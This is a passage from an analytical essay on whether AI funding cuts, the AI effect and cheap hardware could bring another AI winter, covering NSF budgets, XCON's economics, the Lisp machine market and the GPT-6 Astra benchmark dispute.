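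NSF's AI spending would fall by about a third, but AI would take up a much larger share of its budget because the rest would fall faster. An official could therefore truthfully say that NSF was giving AI higher priority even while cutting its funding. For Hendler's condition, total AI spending seems a better measure than AI's share of the budget, because laboratories need the money itself to pay their students.

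Under the House committee's version, NSF's spending on AI could fall or rise. If NSF received $7.0 billion and spent 10.9 percent of it on AI, that would be about $765 million, a fifth less than in 2025. If it spent 16.5 percent, that would be about $1.16 billion, a fifth more. The higher share is plausible because the committee told NSF to prioritise research related to national security, particularly AI and quantum computing.

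Inflation matters more over longer periods. NSF's appropriation grew by 27 percent between 2010 and 2026, or about 1.5 percent a year. American consumer prices rose by roughly 2.5 percent a year, so the budget lost around a seventh of its buying power. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, describes twenty years of flat appropriations and rising mandates. He also argues that the appropriations committees in Congress never stopped defending the agency, which fits their response to the 2026 request.

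### How does a grant come to count as AI?

NITRD explains on its methods page that it created a separate AI category after an executive order required a standard way of counting federal AI funding. Its consolidated reports began with the 2020 budget request, so there is no matching official series for earlier decades, and today's total can't be compared directly with DARPA's budget in 1973.

Each agency sorts its own spending into categories. Core AI includes general methods for machine vision, algorithms for processing language, chips designed for neural networks, and most machine learning. Research on robots goes under robotics, and general work on brain-like computing goes under computing systems. The agency then estimates how much of the spending in these other categories is relevant to AI and reports that portion separately.

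Suppose NSF pays $1 million a year for a project on how warehouse robots learn to avoid people. If officials classify it as robotics and judge 40 percent of it to be AI, it adds $400,000 to the federal AI total. If they decide the next year that the project is mainly about machine learning, it adds the full $1 million. The official figure rises by $600,000, although the researchers are doing the same work on the same budget.

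NITRD's tables suggest that the estimates of these portions are crude. NIH counted 40.3 percent of its research on large-scale data as AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request. The portions of its other categories also stayed the same, apart from rounding. NIH seems to apply fixed percentages instead of reviewing its grants each year, so its figures for these categories would not reflect any increase in biomedical researchers' use of AI over that period. A cut to the whole NIH budget would also appear as a cut in AI, even if every AI project survived.

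This affects the national total because NIH is the largest funder in the table. In 2025, more than three-quarters of its AI spending came from projects that were mainly about something else. Agencies also differ widely in the percentage of spending they count as AI. In 2025, the health agency ARPA-H counted all of its spending on large-scale data research as AI, while NSF counted 30 percent and the Pentagon's research offices outside DARPA counted less than 7 percent.

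DARPA, by contrast, reports no AI portion for its other categories. Its electronics programme, for which the 2026 request is $1.0 billion, therefore adds nothing to the AI total, even though better chips may well help AI. If DARPA counted half of that programme as AI-related, the proposed federal cut would shrink by more than a third with no change in actual spending.

Official figures for the same year can also differ. NITRD reports $890 million in NSF AI spending for 2025, while NSF's own budget lists $965 million. NSF includes education and research infrastructure in its description of AI spending, which could explain some of the gap.

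The older federal series shows $2.98 billion for 2024, and the new one shows $3.91 billion. NITRD describes the older series as nondefence spending, though its list of agencies includes some Pentagon offices. Removing the Pentagon and DARPA from the new series leaves about $3.11 billion, so most of the apparent jump comes from defence. Joining the two series would show a boom in 2024 that didn't happen. The older series shows a fall of nearly 5 percent between 2023 and 2024, before any of the cuts now in dispute.

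Researchers also have their own reasons to change labels. In the AI winter that Drew McDermott imagined in 1984, they rushed to take the name "AI" off their projects. Now they have an incentive to add it, because AI is one of the few fields that both the White House and Congress want to favour. When CNSF objected to the closure of NSF's social science directorate, it argued that this research plays a "central role" in developing AI. That may be true, but CNSF would have had reason to say so even if the role were small. A rise in the AI total during a period of general cuts is therefore somewhat suspect, because some of the increase may come from people redescribing work they already do.

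### Other governments

All of these figures are for the United States. The EU and the UK set their own research budgets, so a US cut does not imply cuts there.

China is the most important comparison but a difficult one to make. SCSP (2024), an American advocacy group, wrote in September 2024 that the Chinese government was increasing public spending on research, subsidising computing power and giving private companies data to train models. It gave no totals. Computing subsidies and free data may not appear in a research budget, so a Chinese figure compiled like NITRD's could omit much of the support companies receive. SCSP wants the United States to invest more, which gives it a reason to emphasise Chinese efforts.

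If China's government is spending more, as SCSP says, an American cut would shift research between countries more than reduce it worldwide, as South Korea's growth did during the American slump of the late 1980s. A fall in American funding would still matter to American universities, but it would be weaker evidence of a coming winter for the whole field than a similar fall was in 1974.

### Has private money made public money unnecessary?

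Companies now spend many times more on AI than the federal government does, so a government cut would probably do less harm than in the 1970s, when the field had few other sponsors. A researcher who loses a federal grant today can often find a job at a company, possibly with better computers and higher pay.

Companies have also paid for some basic research. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, in 2017. According to SCSP, AI research needs so much computing and energy that wealthy companies such as OpenAI and Google dominate the market. If so, even if governments keep funding small university projects, that work may no longer affect the most capable systems.

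The White House partly shares this view. According to Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025), the administration's research memorandum gives industry a growing role in applied research and commercialisation. That doesn't mean the government should leave basic research to companies too. NITRD describes federal AI research as complementing industry's investments, and its priorities include shared datasets, standards and tests. A single company has less reason to pay for these because they are useful to everyone.

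Defenders of public funding make a similar argument about ideas. A company profits most from results it can use before its competitors, so it has an incentive to keep them secret or to choose problems close to its products. Google published the transformer, but nothing obliges it to publish its next advance. NSF's request gives an example from chipmaking, where years of publicly funded research into plasma, the electrically charged gas in etching machines, helped make a manufacturing process possible. The example shows how research can become useful to industry long after a government has paid for it, but NSF is not a neutral source on its own successes, and one case from chipmaking is little evidence of how often this happens in AI.

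Cuts to graduate training are a more concrete concern. NSF's grants and fellowships supported about 40,200 graduate students in 2025, and the agency estimates that the 2027 request would support 13,000. Companies hire people with doctorates but seldom pay for their graduate training. NSF says it will ask industry to help fund graduate fellowships, which suggests it sees the gap too. But NSF supports only about 4 percent of all American graduate students in science and engineering. Universities and other sponsors pay for most of the rest, so even a two-thirds cut in the number NSF supports would leave most students' funding in place.

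Public money can also attract private money. NSF reports that $135 million for nine regional innovation centres brought in more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments. That figure includes commitments from state and local governments, and some of the partners might have invested anyway, so it doesn't measure how much new private money the grants produced.

Much of this dispute depends on what people expect private money to replace. Private money has clearly replaced government money as the main source of funding for building large AI systems. It is much less likely to replace grants for open work that has no product in sight. Total company spending does not show whether it will, because very little of that spending may go to such work.

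Relying on one kind of sponsor is also risky. Government grants are small compared with private investment today, but they don't depend on AI companies' share prices. They would be most valuable after a crash, when investors had left and universities still needed to pay their students. Cutting them during a boom may do little visible harm at the time but leave the field less able to survive a bust.

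### When would the damage show?

Hendler's delay of five to ten years did not match the 1980s very well, but it can still be applied to the present:

- The small fall in NSF's budget in fiscal 2026 would have its effect between 2031 and 2036.
- A cut in fiscal 2027, if Congress agrees to one, would have its effect between 2032 and 2037.
- A winter that began in 2027 would have to come from cuts made between 2017 and 2022.

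NSF's appropriations rose from $7.5 billion in 2017 to $8.9 billion in 2022. Based on that agency's funding alone, Hendler's theory gives no reason to expect an AI winter in the next year or two, though something else could still cause one.

The delay is more plausible for students than for research. A doctorate usually takes about five years or longer, so if universities admit fewer students in 2027, fewer graduates will enter the job market in the early 2030s. The effect on research is much harder to date, because a published result may be useful within months or go unused for decades.

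A cut could also do harm sooner by making other sponsors nervous. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article on earlier slumps, says that the cuts of the 1970s made companies sceptical. That reaction seems less likely now, because the current administration has called AI a national priority even while proposing cuts to the agencies that fund it. Investors therefore have little reason to take the cuts as a sign that the technology has failed.

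## Have AI's successes stopped being recognised, as in the 1980s?

The AI field can lose credit for a working technology in two ways. One is the AI effect, in which the public stops calling a technique AI once it works. The other is disowning, in which AI researchers turn away from their own successful product to work on something else. Hendler's condition is about disowning, though people often confuse the two. The AI effect mainly hides the field's results from voters and politicians. Disowning could do more damage, because the people who know best how to improve the technology may also stop working on it.

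### Early statements of the AI effect

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered "that's not thinking." Larry Tesler, a computer scientist best known for copy and paste, had put it more briefly around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made the remark famous with "AI" in place of "intelligence", which changed its subject from what people count as intelligence to what they count as part of a research field. People usually credit John McCarthy with the complaint that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

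Under some definitions of AI, its successes are almost certain to stop being recognised as AI. Dr. Dobb's (2007), a programmers' magazine, quoted Dennis Merritt's description of AI as making computers do "interesting things that are not in their nature". By that definition, speech recognition stops being AI once every phone has it, because it then seems natural for a computer to do. The magazine also quoted a 1981 handbook that defined AI by the characteristics people associate with human intelligence. That definition is more stable, but a working program can change what people associate with intelligence.

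In other cases the developers never called their work AI. In Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, Thomas Haigh describes how ARPA ran its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM's researchers, working on the same problem, did not think of their work that way. IBM's group gave up on writing grammar rules. Its system learned from a large body of text how likely one word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. Veterans of IBM and Carnegie Mellon later turned this kind of method into dictation software for home computers. A 1990s customer who didn't call that software AI was not necessarily showing the AI effect, since some of the people behind the method had not called it AI either.

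### What XCON did

XCON is the best test of Hendler's claim because it was the most famous expert system in industry. Its designer, John McDermott, called it R1. In *The Formative Years*, his history of the project, McDermott explains that DEC let customers choose their components individually, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything went. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program to do this and failed every time.

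DEC was not eager to try AI again. The manager responsible wanted to believe in McDermott's proposal but was unwilling to pay for it, so McDermott offered to build a prototype first. The prototype took three person-months and had about 250 rules. About sixty people at DEC watched a demonstration in April 1979 and responded with what McDermott calls "guarded enthusiasm". DEC then agreed to support the work.

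One rule in *R1* (McDermott, 1980) applies when the program is placing a disk drive that can connect to two controllers. If the program finds two controllers of the right type with nothing attached, it connects the drive to both. The program keeps a record of the half-finished configuration and looks for rules whose conditions fit it. It applies one, which changes the record so that different rules fit, and repeats this until the order is complete. An average order had 90 components and took about 1,000 steps and two and a half minutes of computer time. The program rarely had to undo a step because its rules usually contained enough knowledge for it to choose the right one.

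McDermott then corrected and added rules with the help of DEC's specialists, and the program tripled in size in five months. It could already configure simple orders in April, so about two-thirds of its eventual knowledge was for special cases. This came "as something of a surprise" to him and was an early sign of how much upkeep the system would need.

DEC tested the program in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that DEC's human configurers did not normally work out. The factory began using the program in January 1980 and had put more than 500 orders through it by June.

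At that point the program had 772 rules. The usual figure of 480, which Haigh also gives, includes only the rules about configuration. The other 292 held more general knowledge that the program needed in order to use the configuration rules.

McDermott's program, the showpiece of the expert-systems boom, owed some of its success to an unusually suitable problem, and he acknowledged his luck. His team had nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If it had, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. He called the VAX "a perfect size", complicated enough to be interesting but not so complicated that it strained the methods of the time.

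### The cost of keeping it going

DEC kept changing its products, so XCON's rules had to change too. By 1987 the system had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week (Soloway et al., 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC had developed a new programming language and was rewriting the whole system.

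Edward Feigenbaum put the cost of this upkeep at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. He gave the figure at a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of all its internal expert systems, not just XCON. That number comes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC specialists.

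DEC claimed savings of $40 million a year, but a rival figure is $40 million over six years. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, gives $25 million a year and says the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. The notes are a weak source, but their figure is a useful middle estimate.

The table subtracts Feigenbaum's upkeep cost from each estimate. It also shows an imaginary company with equally complicated products but a tenth as many orders. That company would save a tenth as much but pay the same for upkeep, because upkeep depends on how often the products change.

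| Estimated savings at DEC | DEC's gain per year after upkeep | Smaller company's gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million a year | $37.3 million | $1.3 million |
| $25 million a year | $22.3 million | −$0.2 million |
| $40 million over six years | $4.0 million | −$2.0 million |

XCON paid for itself at DEC by every estimate, but the smaller company makes money only if DEC's most generous claim is right. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the cost of building the system, and a real company could have chosen a smaller problem. Still, it shows how a system could be a great success for its owner yet a poor guide to whether other companies would profit.

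### Did anybody fail to recognise XCON?

XCON seems to have been well recognised as a success. DEC boasted about it, and textbooks and magazines cited it as proof that expert systems saved money. Feigenbaum received the Turing Award in 1994, well after the market had collapsed. If anything, people relied too heavily on XCON as evidence of what other companies could expect.

According to Haigh, the collapse came because most companies could not do what DEC did. They bought software to automate expertise, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. AI specialists were scarce, which drove up their wages.

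The pioneers who met in 2018 mostly agreed that expert systems were hard to build, but disagreed about whether this had made the industry fail. Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project to encode common sense, said that customers switched off the most powerful features because they did not understand them. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, thought that there had never been much demand, but nearly everyone else disagreed. Denny Brown of the company Teknowledge described a system to detect fraud at car dealerships. Before it was in service, his team tested it on the books of a dealership whose bankruptcy had cost the client $8 million, and it flagged the problem about a year before the bankruptcy. But building systems like this took people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford. The pioneers were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and they had sold the technology,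 so they have reasons to defend it. Still, none of their explanations depends on customers or researchers failing to notice that expert systems worked.

Recognition did fade afterwards. Haigh writes that during the 1990s companies renamed the same basic idea "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. Harmon told the Computer History Museum meeting that the vendors of "business rules" software were all old expert-systems companies, and that, as far as he knew, the bank Wells Fargo at one time had 300 people working on rules. *AI By Any Other Name*, a trade-press article, likewise says that AI vendors avoided the label after the bubble burst and concentrated on practical products such as credit-card fraud detection.

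Feigenbaum remembered an earlier sign of this from a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, some employees of the database company Oracle said they could just put the technique inside their own product, and he thought they probably did. If so, Oracle's customers would have got a little AI without paying an AI company or hearing it called AI.

Most of the renaming came after the slump had started, because the name "AI" had become a handicap, so the loss of recognition looks more like a result of the winter than a cause. It may still have helped the winter to last, since a politician who asked in 1995 what AI had achieved would have found many of its products under other names. Attendance at AI conferences, which had peaked in 1986, kept falling until about 1999.

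Some evidence supports Hendler's narrower point that researchers turned away from AI's successes. Schank's remarks in 1984 about mere "derivatives" of AI are a clear case. But Menzies (2003) took the opposite view in *21st-Century AI*, which had appeared in Hendler's own magazine, IEEE Intelligent Systems. He wrote that the field had many reasons to be proud, and he counted the early successes with expert systems as part of its history. The disowning was probably real but patchy, and it probably did little to bring on the winter.

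### Do researchers disown older language technology today?

Wilson thinks researchers in natural language processing may have "inadvertently" disowned some of their successes. His examples include search, spam detection, text recognition, and programs that identify an author from writing style, which have solved some historical mysteries. He cites publications to show that language research contributed to these products, but he does not try to show that researchers have disowned them.

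Researchers may have moved on to other problems. A researcher who stops working on spam filters because they are good enough, and because email companies employ engineers to maintain them, does the field little harm. It would be more harmful if researchers denied that the filters had anything to do with their field, as Schank did with corporate AI software. Wilson's word "inadvertently" suggests that he means the milder kind of neglect.

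Text recognition also gave AI a success from an approach that the mainstream of the field had dismissed. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, at first with data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the technology went into machines that read cheques. Two of its developers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later became leaders of the current boom. When the work began, mainstream AI researchers paid little attention to neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences and said that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had met with no success. For years, neural network researchers were more likely to call their subject machine learning or pattern recognition than AI. AI researchers rejected the approach before it succeeded and adopted it afterwards, which is the reverse of what Hendler described.

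To the older generation, "AI" now refers to other people's technology. When Haigh asked the pioneers about AI in video games, Lenat said "what is called AI today" had almost nothing to do with their work.

LLMs are today's equivalent of expert systems, and researchers have not abandoned them. Wilson wrote his advice because journalists were asking his colleagues about little besides LLMs. Some prominent people are unimpressed. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, has described current methods as "just fitting a curve to data", and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang would have preferred the name "applied statistics" to "artificial intelligence". Pearl's remark resembles Schank's refusal to count a product as part of the field, but unlike Schank, Pearl names something other researchers can test for. He thinks current methods lack models that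 represent causes and can explain their conclusions.

### Does the public doubt that AI works?

Public opinion of AI is poor, at least in the United States. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wilson cites, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) put the figure at 50 percent and found that only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

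These answers measure worry, and people can worry about AI while thinking highly of its abilities. Someone who expects a program to take over her job presumably thinks it can do the job. The 2025 survey also asked where AI should play a role. About three-quarters of Americans accepted a role for it in forecasting the weather, and around 70 percent did in searching for financial crimes. Large majorities wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. People seem to be objecting to certain uses of AI rather than to technology that doesn't work, although the survey did not ask directly how capable they thought AI was.

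The AI effect is about whether people recognise AI, and Pew came closer to measuring that in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), which quizzed Americans about everyday products. Only three in ten recognised AI in all six examples. About half knew that an email service uses AI to pick out spam, while roughly two-thirds recognised it in a customer-service chatbot. This seems to support Wilson's choice of spam filters as a forgotten success.

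A single quiz can't prove the AI effect, however, because the effect is a change over time, and people who don't connect spam filters with AI may never have done so. The answers are also weak evidence about funding, because the White House and Congress decide federal funding, and in 2026 they were trying to favour AI over other research. Politicians who worry about AI may want to regulate it, but their concern that it is dangerous is very different from Lighthill's complaint that it had achieved little.

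### Do people downgrade an ability once machines have it?

Santoro and Monin (2023) tested a version of this idea in *The AI Effect*. They asked participants how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had first read about advances in AI gave more weight to attributes that people regard as distinctively human, such as personality and relationships, than those who had not.

This partly supports Tesler's remark. People reacted to machines' progress by stressing what machines still lacked. That is a weaker reaction than deciding that an ability such as playing chess never required intelligence. It was also measured minutes after people read an article, so it may not last.

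Another kind of experiment keeps the work the same and changes only the label. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, randomly labelling each one as made by a person or by an AI. Participants gave higher ratings to the pictures labelled as human work. But they were judging how much they valued a picture, and a person can prefer human work without doubting that AI can make pictures.

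The proper test of the AI effect would be to follow the same people over several years as machines acquire a new skill. Neither experiment did this, and it may already be too late to do it for skills such as writing fluent prose.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Experts are harder to judge because they argue about details that outsiders rarely see. Their reaction to GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, is a good example.

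The argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says humans can solve all of the environments. When it published the test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 percent.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model each new situation, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which favours no company, and the higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model has in view.

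OpenAI claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize treated the 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn or do whatever a person can. The newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those they were trained on.

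There is a reasonable case for each score. OpenAI's customers can use Astra with OpenAI's software, so the higher figure may be closer to what they get. People playing an unfamiliar game can take notes, so a model that loses track of its earlier moves is at an artificial disadvantage. But other companies' models might also do much better with software designed for them. Until somebody runs that comparison, the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent does not show how far Astra is ahead of its rivals. People who prefer the lower figure for comparing models want equal conditions, and they still accept that a score rose from below 1 percent to above 60 percent in about six months.

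Neither score could show whether Astra is AGI. A person who learns new games quickly may be bad at running a business or looking after a patient, and the same could be true of a model.

### Moved goalposts and fair corrections

A critic moves the goalposts by setting a standard, seeing a machine meet it, and then demanding something else. A critic who finds a fault in the test is doing useful work. The two can sound alike, but a few questions help to separate them:

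- Did the critic state the requirement before the result came out? DEC and McDermott agreed in advance that R1 should configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly and be easy to extend, so nobody could reasonably have asked for 99 percent afterwards.
- Would people pass? Wilson points to a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, who argued that certain language models cannot think because their accuracy collapses on complex tasks. As he notes, human brains also have limits on the complexity they can handle.
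- Can somebody check the fault, and could correcting it also raise a score? If a programming test rejects correct answers, repairing it helps the models. A critic who only ever finds faults that lower their scores deserves more suspicion.
- What result would the critic accept? If no result would do, the objection isn't really about the test.

ARC Prize's preference for the standard harness is easy to defend on these questions, because the harness is the same for every company's model and the foundation published the higher score too. Its refusal to call Astra AGI is more awkward, because the test has "AGI" in its name and is already the third in a series. Each new version appeared as models were improving on the last, which can look like a retreat. But François Chollet, who created the tests, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that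 are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He had therefore announced in advance that the tests would keep changing. The drawback is that nobody can be sure the standard has been met, since someone might still think of a new task.

Marcus's objection to the AGI claim does not move the goalposts either, unless he had once accepted a high score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof. He doubted neural networks long before the test existed. He could still be wrong, and a critic who keeps doubting after every new result should say more precisely what would change their mind.

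No one in this dispute denied that Astra was AI. In 1984 Schank would not call useful corporate software AI, whereas experts now decline to call a system AGI even though nearly everyone calls it AI. If the AI effect is at work among experts, it seems to apply now to the term AGI. This is probably less harmful to funding, because a sponsor can doubt that AGI has arrived and still credit the field with a very capable product.

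### Products that take the name

Companies now have a strong reason to claim the AI label, which vendors avoided after the 1980s bust. *The State of AI* (2019), by the investment firm MMC Ventures, examined 2,830 European startups that others had classified as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40 percent of them that AI was important to what the company offered. Outside analysts had often applied the label, so not all of these companies had misled anyone. But AI startups attracted more funding than other software companies, so they had little reason to object to the label.

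Regulators have acted against some false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making misleading statements about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000 to settle. Exaggerating the use of AI is now called "AI washing", after "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

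Today a product may bring credit to AI while hardly using it, which is close to the opposite of what happened to expert systems. In the 1990s, a working product could contain AI techniques without the field getting any credit. Too much recognition is also a risk, because sponsors who count weak products as AI may think less of the field when those products fail. Schank had a similar worry in 1984 about badly staffed corporate AI groups.

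The AI label can put customers off. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence, and people were less willing to buy when it was mentioned. The effect was stronger for products that seemed risky, such as expensive electronics or medical devices. A company may therefore do best to advertise its AI to investors but leave the term off its packaging.

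## How could cheap computers harm AI, and is hardware cheap now?

Cheaper computers normally help AI research. Programs that were too slow become usable, more people can try things out, and the same grant pays for more experiments. The current boom grew out of graphics chips that manufacturers were already making in large numbers for video games. Anyone who blames cheap hardware for the late-1980s winter therefore has to explain who lost by it. The claim can mean at least three things:

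- Undercutting: companies that sell special AI computers lose their customers to cheaper ordinary ones.
- Lost standing: laboratories with rare machines lose influence once anybody can own something similar.
- Cheaper computing: a given amount of calculation costs less, whoever sells or owns the computer.

Hendler probably meant that cheap computers cost AI its standing. This reading fits Wilson's summary better than it fits the archived Wikipedia article, which describes undercutting. If price were the only issue, the number of people who owned the hardware would hardly matter. Hendler can't have meant cheaper computing alone, because it does harm only when someone loses a sale or a privilege.

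### Why laboratories wanted a special machine

In 1974, when researchers at MIT began building a computer for Lisp, memory cost one or two cents a bit. A megabyte therefore cost between $84,000 and $168,000, so researchers had to share computers. Weinreb, who co-founded Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory shared one machine with about two megabytes of memory.

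Lisp was slow on ordinary computers partly because programs don't have to declare whether a value is a whole number, a fraction or a list, so the computer has to check a value's type each time it uses it. These checks could make a simple addition take five times as long. The MIT design attached a few extra bits to every value to record its type, and the processor checked them while doing the addition.

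Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Xerox soon wanted machines like MIT's, and in 1980 two companies set out to supply them. Russell Noftsker, who ran one of the companies, Symbolics, for most of the decade, claimed that a Lisp programmer was ten times as productive on his machines as on an alternative. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his customers evidently believed the machines had some advantage, since they paid a great deal for them.

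### The Lisp machine market

Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) built its computers by hand. It sold about a dozen in its first year at $100,000 each, and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. That year Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company. Texas Instruments then grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and brought out its own machine, the Explorer. It won an order for 400 machines from MIT at a price that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match.

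By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million a year. Symbolics had 58 percent of it, LMI 13 percent, Texas Instruments 12 percent and Xerox 9 percent. LMI was already preparing for bankruptcy and filed in April 1987. So the first well-known company to fail had been losing ground to other Lisp machine makers while the market was still large, before cheap workstations had their full effect.

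Symbolics lasted longer. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper at MIT based partly on interviews with the company's founders and engineers, give its revenues for the critical years, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales fell by 45 percent in two years while income from training and consulting doubled. Existing customers apparently still wanted help with their machines, but few new customers were buying. About 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes were in use by 1988.

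The competition came from workstations, single-user computers that Sun and Apollo sold to engineers of all kinds. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. Weinreb gives several reasons why the Sun had become good enough. Intel and Motorola kept improving their ordinary processors, which Sun and its rivals could buy, while Symbolics had to design its own. Programmers had found better ways to run Lisp on those processors. A growing amount of software was also available for Unix, the operating system that workstations shared, and very little of it ran on a Lisp machine.

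Lucid, one of the companies that brought Lisp to the Sun, was founded by programmers who had been working on a Lisp for ordinary computers at Symbolics until it laid them off in 1983 to save money. Weinreb thinks such versions were never quite as good as Symbolics's. The programmer Paul Graham, whose comment appears in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007), says that Lucid's Lisp on a Sun was just as fast, but that he switched because Lisp machines were so complicated that their manuals filled a shelf.

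Lower-priced Lisp machines failed too, so price was not the whole explanation either. In 1985 Xerox was selling them for $9,995 and $15,865, about what a Sun workstation would cost three years later. It moved the business into a separate company in 1988 and closed it the next year. Applied Expert Systems, a Xerox customer, sold a financial planning program that ran only on the more expensive model. Its prospective clients balked at installing a special computer, and most financial planners of the time did not use computers at all. A workstation's advantage was that its owner could use it for other things if the AI program disappointed.

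Texas Instruments dropped the Explorer in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

### Did cheap hardware cause the slump?

Symbolics had other problems too. Graylin and colleagues blame its managers, who let the research department set the company's direction and delivered one new generation of machines about two years late. Its investors also cut projects that could have given it a cheaper product, including one with Intel. Graylin and colleagues think Symbolics had already sold a machine to nearly everyone who wanted one. They attribute much of the early demand to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, which paid for expert systems that the company's customers were building. Weinreb doubts that missile defence mattered so much, but he agrees that Symbolics depended on government money. DARPA grants had ultimately paid for many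 of the machines, and DARPA cut its funding in the late 1980s.

There is a fairly good way to separate these explanations. If cheap workstations had only taken over the hardware business, companies that sold Lisp for ordinary computers should have done very well as Symbolics declined. They did badly:

- Lucid had agreements with Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, yet its revenue never rose above $5 million. The big manufacturers lost interest when they saw that the market for Lisp was not growing fast enough.
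- Gold Hill, which sold Lisp for personal computers, shrank from 85 employees at its height to 21, and then laid off eleven of those in March 1990.
- Teknowledge, an expert-systems company, announced at the end of 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for the mainstream language C. It still lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million.

Demand must have fallen, and the workstation makers can't have caused all of the drop. Some companies survived by moving to ordinary computers. One of them, Inference, rewrote its software for IBM and DEC machines and personal computers, but for several years it made its profits from consulting.

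Falling software prices hurt the AI industry even where special hardware wasn't involved. Teknowledge sold an expert-system tool for personal computers at $12,000, and by 1988 a rival was selling one for $99. A program for planning factory operations cost $136,000 in 1987, and by 1990 its new owner was selling a personal-computer version for $4,000. At that price, a seller needs 34 times as many customers to earn the same revenue. Expert systems could not attract that many because each one still needed scarce specialists to build and maintain it.

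The hardware business was also only part of the boom. Senator cites estimates of around $1 billion in commercial AI investment in 1985, compared with about $200 million in Lisp machine sales in 1986. Comparing investment with sales is rough, but it suggests that most of the money at risk was outside the hardware business.

Cheap hardware probably determined which companies sold the computers and made the crash faster and more visible, but the slump happened mainly because customers stopped wanting expert systems. Nobody can measure precisely how much each cause contributed, because Sun's rise, DARPA's retreat and the disappointment with expert systems all hit the same companies within about two years.

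Hendler probably meant that AI lost standing, which is plausible but has less evidence behind it than undercutting. Early Lisp machines had windows, a mouse and a network connection when most computers had none of these, so a visitor to an AI laboratory could see the future of computing in general. David Moon, a Symbolics engineer, told Graylin and colleagues that others did these things "better and cheaper" a few years later. An AI laboratory in 1988 no longer looked so far ahead of an engineering office full of Sun workstations. But these accounts don't show that any sponsor cut a laboratory's funding for that reason, and DARPA had other reasons for its retreat.

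### Could somebody undercut Nvidia?

AI depends on specialized hardware again. Nvidia's processors suit neural networks much better than ordinary processors do because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia therefore seems the obvious modern counterpart to Symbolics.

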